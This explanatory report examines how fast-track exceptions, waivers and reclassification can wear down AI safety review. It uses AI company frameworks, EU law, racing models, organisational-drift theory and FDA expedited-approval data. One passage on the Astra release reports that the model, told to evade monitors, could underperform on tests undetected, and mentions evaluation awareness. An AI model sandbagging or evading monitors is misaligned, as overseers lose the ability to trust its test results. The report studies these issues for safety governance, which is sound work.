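# How fast-track exceptions wear down AI safety review

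## Safety review, its exceptions and four signs of wear

Safety review is the checking a developer does before letting people use an AI model. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which are built by a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reviewers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run the model. They also check whether the safeguards against these dangers work.

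A review gate is a point at which a product may not go forward until a named person or body has checked it against stated requirements. In AI, the practice is only a few years old. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it and OpenAI had set up such a gate, their joint Deployment Safety Board, in 2021, before any law or outside commitment called for one, and that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

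Most safety reviews allow exceptions. Drug regulators approve some medicines on less evidence, space agencies waive some of their own requirements, and AI companies write exceptions into their rules, often for decent reasons. But a company that loses customers every week it waits has a commercial motive to use an exception whenever one is available. After enough repetitions, the exception may become the usual route, and the full review may rarely be carried out. Whether this happens in AI is an empirical question, and even defining what would count as evidence of it requires care.

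### How a company reviews a model

A safety framework is an AI company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of danger requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two danger levels in each area. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms outside this framework.

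Review begins with pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Every model the framework covers takes a set of automated tests, each with a warning score that OpenAI has fixed in advance. Testers use a version that almost never refuses a request, to find out the most a determined attacker could get out of the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger level, or ask for a "deep dive", slower work such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts.

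For a model at the High level, staff also write a report on safeguards. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The group reads the report and recommends release, further testing or stronger protection, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. They can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision. However, the group's members owe their positions to the same leadership that decides on the launch.

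OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release needs a deeper look and, in its words, "when available and feasible". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of testing: independent laboratories run their own tests, reviewers check OpenAI's methods, and specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. Some testers get versions with fewer safeguards or can read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay all testers and never ties payment to the result. It also reviews and approves their reports before publication.

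At launch the company publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. These cards have become very long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's cards, gives the card's length as 319 pages and skips parts of it.

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows the steps in order. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments, had left the company unable to rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then announced that a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first. Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated it Critical in cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level, and described tighter isolation inside the company and new monitoring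 of the model's use of tools. The overview also reported that when testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform in tests without detection. The system card lists a related limit, "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to notice that it is taking a test. Because of such limits, a company can follow every step of a review and still miss something.

### Which steps the law requires

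In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* described safety evaluations in the United States and Britain as voluntary. The European Union has since made some evaluations compulsory. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2025, requires developers of models "with systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and test them by attacking them. *Recital 114* of the Act's preamble, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for these evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first appearance on the market.

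The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. It explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it can demand access to a model, require changes or ask a company to withdraw the model, but prefers to start with technical talks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

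The details are in a code of practice, which the European Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. xAI signed only the part on safety, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety part the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

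Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company completes a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Independent outsiders also test the model, but the company may skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already qualified as a safe reference, or if it searched early for testers and found nobody qualified. The company sends a report to the EU's AI Office by release day, but no official has to approve the launch.

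European law requires a company to test its model and reduce the risks, while the internal advisory group and the form of the system card are the company's own choices. (American rules, chiefly California's SB 53 and a federal framework for seeing models before release, divide required from voluntary steps differently.) OpenAI keeps separate documents for required and voluntary steps. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets the European and Californian rules, and says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework also includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A company can cut back on these voluntary practices and still meet its legal minimum, so their decline may never show up as a breach.

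### Four ways round the gate

The normal route is the full review that the rules require when no exception applies. At a hypothetical company called Larkspur, this means twenty working days of tests for every new model, including one week with an outside biology team.

An expedited route is a review that requires less time, less evidence or both for products that meet set conditions. Larkspur might approve a model after five days of automated tests if it scores no higher than its predecessor on any test of dangerous ability. The "similarly safe or safer" exception in the European Commission's chapter is an expedited route. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks (negligible differences aside), raise no materially different scenario of harm, and have no known feature likely to increase the risk. OpenAI's framework has a clause called "fast track",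 but that clause lets the advisory group deal urgently with a danger that is developing quickly, and does not shorten the review before launch.

An emergency route gives temporary permission on a lower standard of evidence, justified by a declared emergency. For example, if malicious software were shutting down hospitals, the government could declare an emergency and allow Larkspur to give hospitals a half-tested defensive model for ninety days.

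A waiver, which security staff call an exception, is a decision to let one case go ahead without meeting a requirement that applies to it. For example, when the biology team cancels a week before launch, Larkspur's chief executive signs a memo releasing the model without its test, so there is at least a record of the decision.

Exemption by classification leaves much less evidence, because the company avoids review by labelling the product as something the rule does not cover. Larkspur trains a far stronger model and calls it version 4.1. Its rules apply to "new models", so this update needs no waiver. OpenAI has tried to prevent this by covering updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and by leaving doubtful cases to the advisory group. Somebody still has to notice the increase, and minor updates skip the tests most likely to reveal it.

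Early permission often comes with a follow-up duty, which is work that must be done afterwards by a set date, such as a confirmatory drug trial or a security repair. The European Commission's chapter gives two examples. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it hands over an interim version immediately. If a reference model loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another one or to put the dependent model through everything it skipped. An exception still in force after its reason or time limit has passed is a standing exception. Larkspur's hospital model is an example if it is still running a year later.

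### Measuring wear

Wear is a lasting loss, caused by repeated exceptions, in any of four measures of a review: its reach, time, follow-up or standard. A single reckless waiver does not count as wear, even if it does great harm.

One sign of wear is the share of cases that take the exception. The total should include every product that ought to have gone through safety review, but Larkspur's records will omit version 4.1, which was exempted by classification. Heavy use of this kind of exemption therefore makes the recorded share lower than the true share.

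The next sign is the time allowed for review. A sensible measure is the number of business days between testers receiving a nearly final model and the launch decision. As a benchmark, the European Commission's chapter treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Public dates are a poor substitute for this measure. OpenAI first warned about Astra 27 days before the release, but testing had begun before the warning, so the 27 days are not the length of the review.

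A shorter review also isn't necessarily a less thorough one. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and quoted Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, as replying that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". He may be right. If software can ask a model in an afternoon the same thousand questions that experts used to ask over three weeks, and it catches the same dangers, the review has lost nothing. OpenAI can check this by running the slow and quick tests on the same models and counting what the quick one misses. Its deep dives exist partly for this purpose, so a drop in their number would be more worrying than a drop in the number of days spent on review.

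Another sign is the share of follow-up duties that companies complete on time. This share should count only duties that have come due. Otherwise, a recent burst of early permissions will make companies look neglectful when their follow-up work is not due yet.

The standard of evidence is the hardest of the four signs to measure. Partial measures include how many independent tests a reviewer wants and what score triggers extra safeguards, but the burden of proof also matters. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a danger level when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If a company with this practice began to wait for positive proof of danger, its standard would fall a long way, even if its reviews took as long as before and nobody used an exception.

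### Why a rising share proves little by itself

Suppose an industry puts 100 models a year through review. Some are modest upgrades, and 90% of these qualify for the expedited route. The rest are new models, and 10% of these qualify. The table shows the first year and two possible versions of the second.

| | Upgrades | Upgrades on fast route | New models | New models on fast route | Overall fast-route share |
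|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 8 (10%) | 26% |
| Year 2, more upgrades | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 2 (10%) | 74% |
| Year 2, looser standard | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 56 (70%) | 74% |

To get the overall share, multiply each type's fraction of the total by its fast-route rate and add the results. In year 1 that is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. In both versions of year 2 it rises to 74%. In the "more upgrades" version, reviewers are as strict as before, but companies submit more products that qualify. In the other version, the products are the same as before, but reviewers let seven times as many new models take the fast route. The two versions have the same overall share but can be told apart by the rates within each type.

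But they can do so only if the types are accurate. If companies relabel 60 of the 80 new models as upgrades, and reviewers pass 90% of anything with that label, the records will match the "more upgrades" row exactly. So the sorting has to be based on something other than the company's label, such as test scores.

The mix of AI releases seems to be changing. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could release better models more often than ever, because newer methods add capabilities with less training. Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 included models behind its own frontier. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. A lighter check could be appropriate for such a model. But in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, another model behind the frontier, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned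 behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. It could report this because it had run the tests anyway. Even counting cases takes judgement. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. Whether that counts as one case or two depends on whether the review is meant to check the model or the safeguards.

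### What each kind of evidence can show about AI

Nobody outside the companies has a full count of AI releases that took an exception, so much of the evidence has to come from other fields. Medicine has the best records. Regulators have logged decisions on drugs and devices for decades, and researchers can estimate all four signs from those logs. But in medicine a government agency decides whether a product can be sold, while reviewers at an AI company work for the seller, which may make them easier to wear down. On the other hand, an AI company can repair a safeguard the day after launch, and a drug maker cannot change pills that patients have already taken. Medical figures therefore show that a pattern is possible and roughly how large it can get, but they do not give a rate for AI.

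Emergency authorizations are useful more narrowly, for finding out whether temporary permissions end. They are a weaker guide to ordinary commercial hurry, because a pandemic changes the consequences of delay. Waivers in spaceflight and information security are closer to the AI case, since there an organisation sets aside its own rules to keep to its own schedule. The evidence on these waivers is subject to selection bias, because investigators go through a space agency's waivers after a disaster but do not examine the many that did no harm.

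Theories of organisations can explain how an exception becomes a habit and what might prevent that, but not how often either happens. Company frameworks and government policies establish which exceptions are allowed. The evidence of what people actually do inside AI companies is mostly testimony and leaked material. It can prove that a particular test was cut short, but not what share of tests were, because no one knows how many uneventful reviews went unmentioned. Delayed and cancelled releases can prove that a review requirement was enforced, but not how often, because companies choose which of them to announce.

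## Theories of why exceptions spread or stay rare

Economists, sociologists, engineers and constitutional lawyers have tried to explain why exceptions multiply, and they disagree about whether the people involved realize they are departing from normal procedure. In the economic accounts, a company deliberately cuts its precautions because it gains by doing so. In the sociological and engineering accounts, conscientious people stop noticing the departure. The difference matters because a fine may deter a company that cuts precautions for gain but won't deter staff who believe they are following the rules.

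### What a faster review is worth

In a hypothetical example, a firm has a model ready for review, and each week of delay costs it $50 million. The normal route takes eight weeks and the expedited route takes two, so a successful request for the expedited route saves six weeks, or $300 million. If 60% of requests succeed, the expected gain from each request is 0.6 × $300 million, or $180 million.

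The firm has to weigh this against the cost of applying and any later penalty. Suppose applying costs $5 million, which leaves $175 million, and a refusal loses no time. A penalty can follow only if the request succeeds, so the firm would prefer the full review only if the expected penalty per fast release exceeded about $292 million ($175 million ÷ 0.6). If the firm thinks it has a 5% chance of paying, the penalty itself would have to be about $5.8 billion. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover, which reaches that sum only for a company with an annual turnover of at least about $194 billion. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation can cost more than a fine, but a smaller firm that feared only the fine would apply every time.

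A rival's fast release can change which route a firm chooses. Suppose the rival is already selling its model, customers are leaving, and each week of delay costs the firm $80 million. The expected gain from the fast route rises to 0.6 × 6 × $80 million, or $288 million. If applying and the expected penalty together cost $200 million, the firm would have chosen the full review before the rival's release but will choose the fast route after it. A rival's release can also make the fast route less attractive. If most of the value lay in being first, and the rival has already taken it, a week of delay might cost only $30 million. The expected gain then falls to $108 million, and the firm would do better to choose the full eight-week review.

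Part of the $50 million is probably business that the firms take from each other. When both use the fast route, those gains cancel out, and each firm loses six weeks of review for very little gain.

### How far rivals undercut each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates where this kind of undercutting stops. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers losing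 to a rival as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But with *n* teams, it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, when *se*/µ = 1/*n*. That gives *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), which is 50% for two teams and 80% for five when µ and *e* are both 1.

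These risks are alarmingly high given that the model assumes every team understands the danger perfectly. They depend heavily on enmity. If *e* falls to 0.5, teams in a two-team race take full precautions, though a five-team race still carries a 60% risk. With µ and *e* back at 1, the risk in a two-team race rises from 50% to 67% when teams know about capabilities, whether they know only their own or everyone's.

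Armstrong and colleagues assume one race, one winner and no outsider checking anyone's precautions. AI companies release models repeatedly, and several can sell at once, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary releases, though the reasoning about small cuts still does. An exception is a convenient way to make such a cut because the company's published rules stay the same.

More recent models disagree about how strong the pressure to race is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the danger of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and do not race if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold a moderate pace, which seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest. The difference may arise because firms pacing themselves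 over time need to see that the other is doing the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which governments either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is worse than defeat by a rival, self-interest can favour a moratorium. The pressure to race therefore depends heavily on how bad the players think a disaster would be compared with losing. It should be close to its strongest for a routine product release, where staff expect no disaster at all.

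*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules of a two-company game by Domingos and Han in which a safe move advances a company by 1.0 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe move looks better in every round, but later brings a growing chance of losing everything, including the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players facing the same two options responded to their opponent's previous behaviour, and that those who were behind tended more towards the unsafe option. This experimental result fits the example of the imaginary firm whose calculation changed when its rival launched, although players in a game have no customers to injure.

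### How people come to accept a deviation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked for a knowing gamble of this kind at NASA and didn't find one. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) retraces her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because the O-rings, rubber-like seals in its booster rocket joints, had failed. A presidential commission concluded that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan began with the same belief and closely studied the three most controversial alleged violations. She found that NASA's rules allowed all three, and that even the waivers were signed documents that followed a set procedure.

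Vaughan called what had happened the normalization of deviance, the process by which people in an organisation come to treat a departure from the expected standard as normal. The same five steps recurred launch after launch. Engineers found damage to the seals after a flight, officially recorded it as a possible danger, analysed it, and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew again. Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis. The first acceptance mattered most because it set a numerical standard for tolerable damage, which became a precedent after the next successful flight. Over the years, the engineers and their managers agreed to accept more and more damage.

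Vaughan gives three causes. First, the repeated decisions produced a shared belief that the damage was safe, which she calls the "production of culture". Second, budget cuts and launch schedules had made compromises between cost, time and safety an ordinary part of the job, which she calls the "culture of production". Third, the organisation's layers hid the seriousness of the problem from people who could have stopped the flights, without anyone needing to conceal it. She calls this "structural secrecy". Engineers at the lowest level of NASA's launch review argued for whole days over thick packages of charts, but by the top level the case was down to two pages and ten minutes. An AI company's advisory group, which reads reports on tests that other people ran, could easily end up in the same position as NASA's top-level reviewers.

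This process depends on ambiguous evidence. After a shuttle flight with damage, several might return without any, so a repair appeared to have worked, and damage that kept recurring began to look routine. But Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that NASA always halted flights for problems that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. In AI, exceptions should therefore weaken a test with a fixed pass mark less than a judgement about whether some odd behaviour matters.

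Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who fought hardest against the Challenger launch, complained to Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because a theory that explains everyone's conduct by culture can't easily explain his. The theory also has a selection problem, because Vaughan chose the case after a disaster. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan 2024) partly addresses this by comparing NASA with American air traffic control, which had the same shortage of money and the same deadlines but stayed safe. Controllers argue openly, share authority between sites and belong to a union. Since the 1990s they have also had a legal right to a say in new technology. When the merger of two Boston control facilities led to conflict and a control room where people couldn't hear each other, a group of managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room and redivided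 the airspace.

So drift isn't inevitable. However, this comparison covers only two organisations. Aeroplanes are also a standardised technology, while every shuttle flight was partly an experiment, and a new frontier model is more like the shuttle.

### Drift under cost pressure

NASA's engineers made official decisions to accept the damage. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought safety could also decay without such decisions. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first puts the company out of business, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

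Within the limits set by finances, effort and safety, people keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers steer work away from financial failure and workers steer it away from excessive effort, so it drifts toward the safety limit. Safety campaigns counter this drift only while someone keeps them going.

Several layers of protection can hide the drift. If one layer fails and the others hold, nothing visible happens, so nobody learns from the failure. How far each person can safely cut back also depends on what people in other departments have done to their own layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each been saving money in their own area and none could see the whole operation. An AI company could get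 into similar trouble if its testers shortened their work because they expected monitoring after release to catch any problems, while the monitoring team watched less closely because the model had passed its tests.

Rasmussen assumes that competition is strong, that people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, and that they can't see the safety limit. Because they can't see it, he proposes showing them where it is and letting them practise working near it. He thinks widening the safety margin alone does little, because people adapt and use up the extra margin.

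### Temporary powers that stay

Constitutional lawyers have studied exceptions that fail to end, a problem that gets less attention in these accounts. Gross (2003) writes in *Chaos and Rules* that governments justify emergency powers by assuming they can keep emergencies separate from normal times. He thinks this assumption is wrong and describes several ways it fails.

Exceptions can spread simply by being renewed. Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* gives the example of France, which declared a 12-day state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of 2015, kept renewing it for two years, and wrote several of the powers into permanent law just before it expired. Exceptions can also spread because the starting point shifts. In a new crisis, officials measure what they need against the powers they had in the last one, so they adopt stronger powers and the older ones come to look mild. In 1951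 Menachem Begin, then Israel's opposition leader, called the emergency regulations inherited from British rule tyrannical and immoral. Years later his own government reformed part of them but declared that the state could not give up special measures.

Exceptions also spread because they are convenient. From 1974 Israeli governments used emergency powers almost routinely in labour disputes, often with no special urgency, because ordering people back to work was easier than negotiating. Precedent also helps exceptions spread. Britain limited the right to silence in Northern Ireland in 1988, citing terrorism, and six years later extended nearly identical rules to other parts of the country. People who hadn't objected the first time found it hard to object when the limits applied to them.

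Gross developed the argument with Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, later a United Nations expert on counter-terrorism, in their book *Law in times of crisis* (2006). An obvious remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a power lapse on a set date. In *Emergency's Challenges* (2020), Gross dismisses such clauses as "mere bumps" on the road to normalization. Johnson is more hopeful. He blames constitutions that have detailed rules for how an emergency begins but very little on how it ends, and he points to Germany, which has four kinds of emergency, each with its own requirements, and limits how long they last.

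The mechanism requires that the people who benefit from a power also decide whether to keep it, and that the harms fall on others or come later. Both conditions could hold inside a company. But Gross was writing in 2003 about violent crises, in which fear drives much of the effect. He also illustrates his mechanisms with powers that lasted and does not count the ones that lapsed.

### How standing exceptions pile up

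A little arithmetic shows how much the ending of exceptions matters. This model is again an illustration. Imagine a company with 1,000 AI systems in use, all of them meeting its safety requirements at the start. In each period, 10% of the normal cases become exceptions and 2% of the exceptions close. The share of exceptions, *x*, stops changing when as many open as close:

0.10 × (1 − *x*) = 0.02 × *x*

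The solution is *x* = 10/(10 + 2), or about 83%. At that point 833 systems run under an exception, and about 17 exceptions open and 17 close in each period. The share reaches 39% after five periods and 60% after ten, although the company grants exceptions to no more than a tenth of its normal cases in each period.

If 30% of exceptions close in each period, the long-run share is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If only 2% close, halving the rate of new exceptions from 10% to 5% reduces the share only to 5/(5 + 2), or 71%. A company in this position would do better to put its effort into closing old exceptions than into refusing new ones.

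The model treats all cases as alike and keeps both rates fixed. If Vaughan and Gross are right about precedent, the rate of new exceptions should rise as exceptions become familiar. If the opening rate rose to 20% and the closing rate stayed at 30%, the share would be 40% instead of 25%. The model also applies only to things that persist, such as a missing safeguard on an AI model that people are still using. A company reviews a release once, so the share of releases that take the fast route depends on how many enter it, and the closing rate doesn't apply.

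### The case for exceptions

A review process that allowed no exceptions would also have serious faults. Testers who spend eight weeks on a minor upgrade can't spend that time on a much more capable model, so matching the depth of a review to the risk can make releases safer overall. Uniform rules fit some cases badly, too. The air traffic controllers Vaughan studied regularly adapted national procedures to their own airspace because standard changes did not work everywhere, and she counts this improvisation among the reasons the system stayed safe.

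One way to keep exceptions rare is to build flexibility into the rule. *The Emergency Paradox* argues that ordinary legal principles are flexible enough to deal with terrorism or a pandemic without a state of exception. An AI safety review that scales its tests to the risk would likewise need few waivers. The drawback is that reviewers then make decisions about test levels as part of the normal process, where nobody counts them.

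Allowing exceptions can also reduce secret rule-breaking. Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by doing so. Even operators of nuclear power stations modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons. A company that forbids all exceptions will probably still have them in secret, whereas a waiver at least leaves a record with a name, a reason and a date.

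Gross similarly proposes that officials who believe they must break the law in an extreme crisis should do so openly and let the public approve or condemn it afterwards. Because they can't be sure of approval, they will hesitate, and the law itself stays unchanged. However, NASA signed and recorded its waivers, and its standards still kept slipping. A record helps only if someone outside the project reads it and compares each case with the original standard rather than with what the last exception allowed.

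Delay also costs everyone else. Suppose that six more weeks of review deprive the public of $300 million in benefits, and that the harm the review might prevent would cost $300 billion, an amount within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The extra weeks are worth it if they lower the chance of that harm by more than 0.1 percentage points. They might well do that for a new frontier model, but probably not for a small update to a model that has already passed, so requiring the full eight weeks for such an update would probably make people worse off.

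### What each theory predicts

None of these writers used the four signs of wear, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the mechanisms they describe. The last row shows the pattern to expect if exceptions work as intended.

| Theory | Share taking the exception | Time for review | Follow-up duties | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Rises slowly, each case citing earlier ones | Long at the working level, short at the top | Permanent repairs wait while nothing goes wrong | Falls in small, documented steps |
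| Drift under cost pressure | May look flat, because people cut corners without asking | Shrinks where costs and workload press hardest | Slip unseen while other protections hold | Safety margins shrink without a decision |
| Emergency powers | Jumps in a crisis and stays high | Emergency speed becomes the usual speed | Deadlines get repeated extensions | The last emergency's standard becomes the starting point |
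| Racing | Jumps after a rival's fast release | Shrinks at competing firms together | Lapse when the penalty is less than the saving | Falls furthest at firms that are behind |
| Exceptions in proportion to risk | Rises only with the number of low-risk products | Shorter for low-risk products only | Companies complete them on time | Holds steady for products of equal risk |

Several theories in the table predict a rising share of exceptions, so a rise would do little to distinguish them. A better test is whether reviews lengthen again when rivals slow down. They should if companies were only responding to competition, and the earlier shortening would then not count as wear, because it was reversible. If precedent and habit have taken over, reviews will stay short even after the original reason for hurrying has gone.

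## How often drugs and medical devices take the faster route

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs and medical devices may be sold in the United States, and it records which ones took a faster route. Nearly three-quarters of new drugs now take one, as do almost all devices that contain AI. The FDA also records each product's type, so researchers can check whether the agency began granting faster routes more readily or companies submitted different kinds of products.

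### What the four drug programmes speed up

A company normally tests a new drug in three phases, starting with a few dozen people and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA then aims to decide within ten months. Four programmes shorten parts of this process. The table describes them, mostly following *Use of US Food and Drug Administration Expedited Drug Development and Review* (2022) by Monge, Sigelman and colleagues, all of them FDA officials.

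| Programme | Which drugs qualify | What gets quicker | Lower standard of evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast track (1988) | Drugs for a serious condition with an unmet medical need | Development, through early advice; the FDA also reads the application in parts | Disputed |
| Priority review (1992) | Drugs that would be a significant improvement for a serious condition | The FDA's review, with a goal of 6 months instead of 10 | No |
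| Accelerated approval (1992) | Drugs for a serious condition with a meaningful advantage over existing treatments | Market entry, which comes before the confirmatory trials are complete | Yes, a surrogate endpoint is enough |
| Breakthrough therapy (2012) | Drugs for a serious condition whose early clinical data show a substantial improvement | Development, through intensive advice from senior staff; the FDA also reads the application in parts | No |

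A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory measurement or scan result that stands in for what patients care about. For example, a cancer drug might win accelerated approval because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether it prolongs life. The surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must run follow-up trials to confirm it.

Fast track is harder to classify. Kesselheim, Wang and colleagues (2015) say in *Trends in utilization of FDA expedited drug development and approval programs, 1987-2014* that fast track formally changes what evidence is enough for approval, because the 1988 version allowed approval after a single mid-sized trial. Monge and colleagues mention only that the FDA advises companies and reviews their applications in parts.

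A drug for a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans can also get "orphan" status, which brings tax credits and up to seven years of protection from competitors. Orphan status is not an expedited programme, but some studies count it as one, which raises their totals.

### Four decades of rising use

Kesselheim and colleagues checked which of the 774 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1987 to 2014 had fast track, priority review, accelerated approval or orphan status. They left out breakthrough therapy because it was too new. The average drug had 0.53 of these in 1987 and 1.72 in 2014. The odds that a drug had at least one rose by 2.4% a year, and the trend was almost the same without orphan status. The share of drugs with at least one rose more slowly than the odds. Over 27 years, a 2.4% annual rise in the odds would take a share of 45% to about 61%.

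Monge and colleagues found that the share of drug-indication pairs using at least one of the four programmes rose from 42% (11 of 26) in 2008 to 75% (41 of 55) in 2021. They used the FDA's internal database and counted each approved use of a new drug separately, which gave 581 pairs for 2008 to 2021. They did not count orphan status as a programme.

Starting from 2008 exaggerates the change somewhat. In the older study, the share peaked in 2005 at 15 of 20 drugs, also 75%, so 2008 was probably a low point. So few drugs are approved each year that a handful can change the share a lot.

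The rise seems to have levelled off since 2021. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that 33 of the 46 new drugs its drug centre approved in 2025 (72%) used at least one expedited programme. Nordyke, Jensen and Hooda's *RISING LEVELS OF INNOVATION IN EXPEDITED DESIGNATIONS AMONG FDA-APPROVED DRUGS* reports 82% for 2024, but it also counts orphan status. Including orphan drugs raises the FDA's 2025 figure to 37 of 46 (80%), so the two years look much alike.

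There is no comparable share for 2026 yet. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 new drugs up to 11 September, with their ingredients and uses but not the expedited programmes they used. The pace of approvals is similar to recent years. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Mid-Year Review* (2026) counted 24 by the middle of the year, compared with 22 at the same point in 2024 and 26 in 2023.

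These shares combine drugs that got very different kinds of help. Of the 363 pairs in Monge and colleagues' study that used a programme, only 82 had accelerated approval, the one programme that clearly lowers the standard of evidence. In 2025, 10 of the 33 drugs had only fast track, breakthrough status or both, so they got more attention from the FDA but neither a six-month review goal nor a lower standard. The other 23, which had a six-month review goal, a lower standard or both, made up half of all new drugs that year, compared with 58% for 2008 to 2021. Part of the difference may arise because the FDA's 2025 list leaves out drugs whose companies redeemed a voucher for a priority review. Even so, this more consequential help doesn't appear to have become more common.

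The share of drugs given accelerated approval may not be rising. It was 14% from 2008 to 2021 and 24% (11 drugs) in 2025. Nordyke and colleagues found it roughly stable at 17% from 2012 to 2024, so 2025 could be the start of a rise or an unusual year.

### Rare diseases and cancer

The rise may simply reflect companies developing more drugs for rare diseases and cancer, where patients often have no good treatment and a faster route makes sense. *FDA approvals of specialty drugs, 2000-2024* describes a sustained shift toward these complex, expensive drugs. Of their approved uses, 55% were in rare diseases and 46% in cancer.

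Comparing the figures for orphan drugs with those for other drugs tests this explanation. The 2008 and 2021 figures are from Monge and colleagues and count drug-indication pairs. The 2025 figures count drugs, and come from matching the FDA's list of orphan drugs with its list of drugs that used a programme.

| | 2008 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphan drugs using a programme | 8 of 9 (89%) | 25 of 28 (89%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
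| Other drugs using a programme | 3 of 17 (18%) | 16 of 27 (59%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| All | 11 of 26 (42%) | 41 of 55 (75%) | 33 of 46 (72%) |

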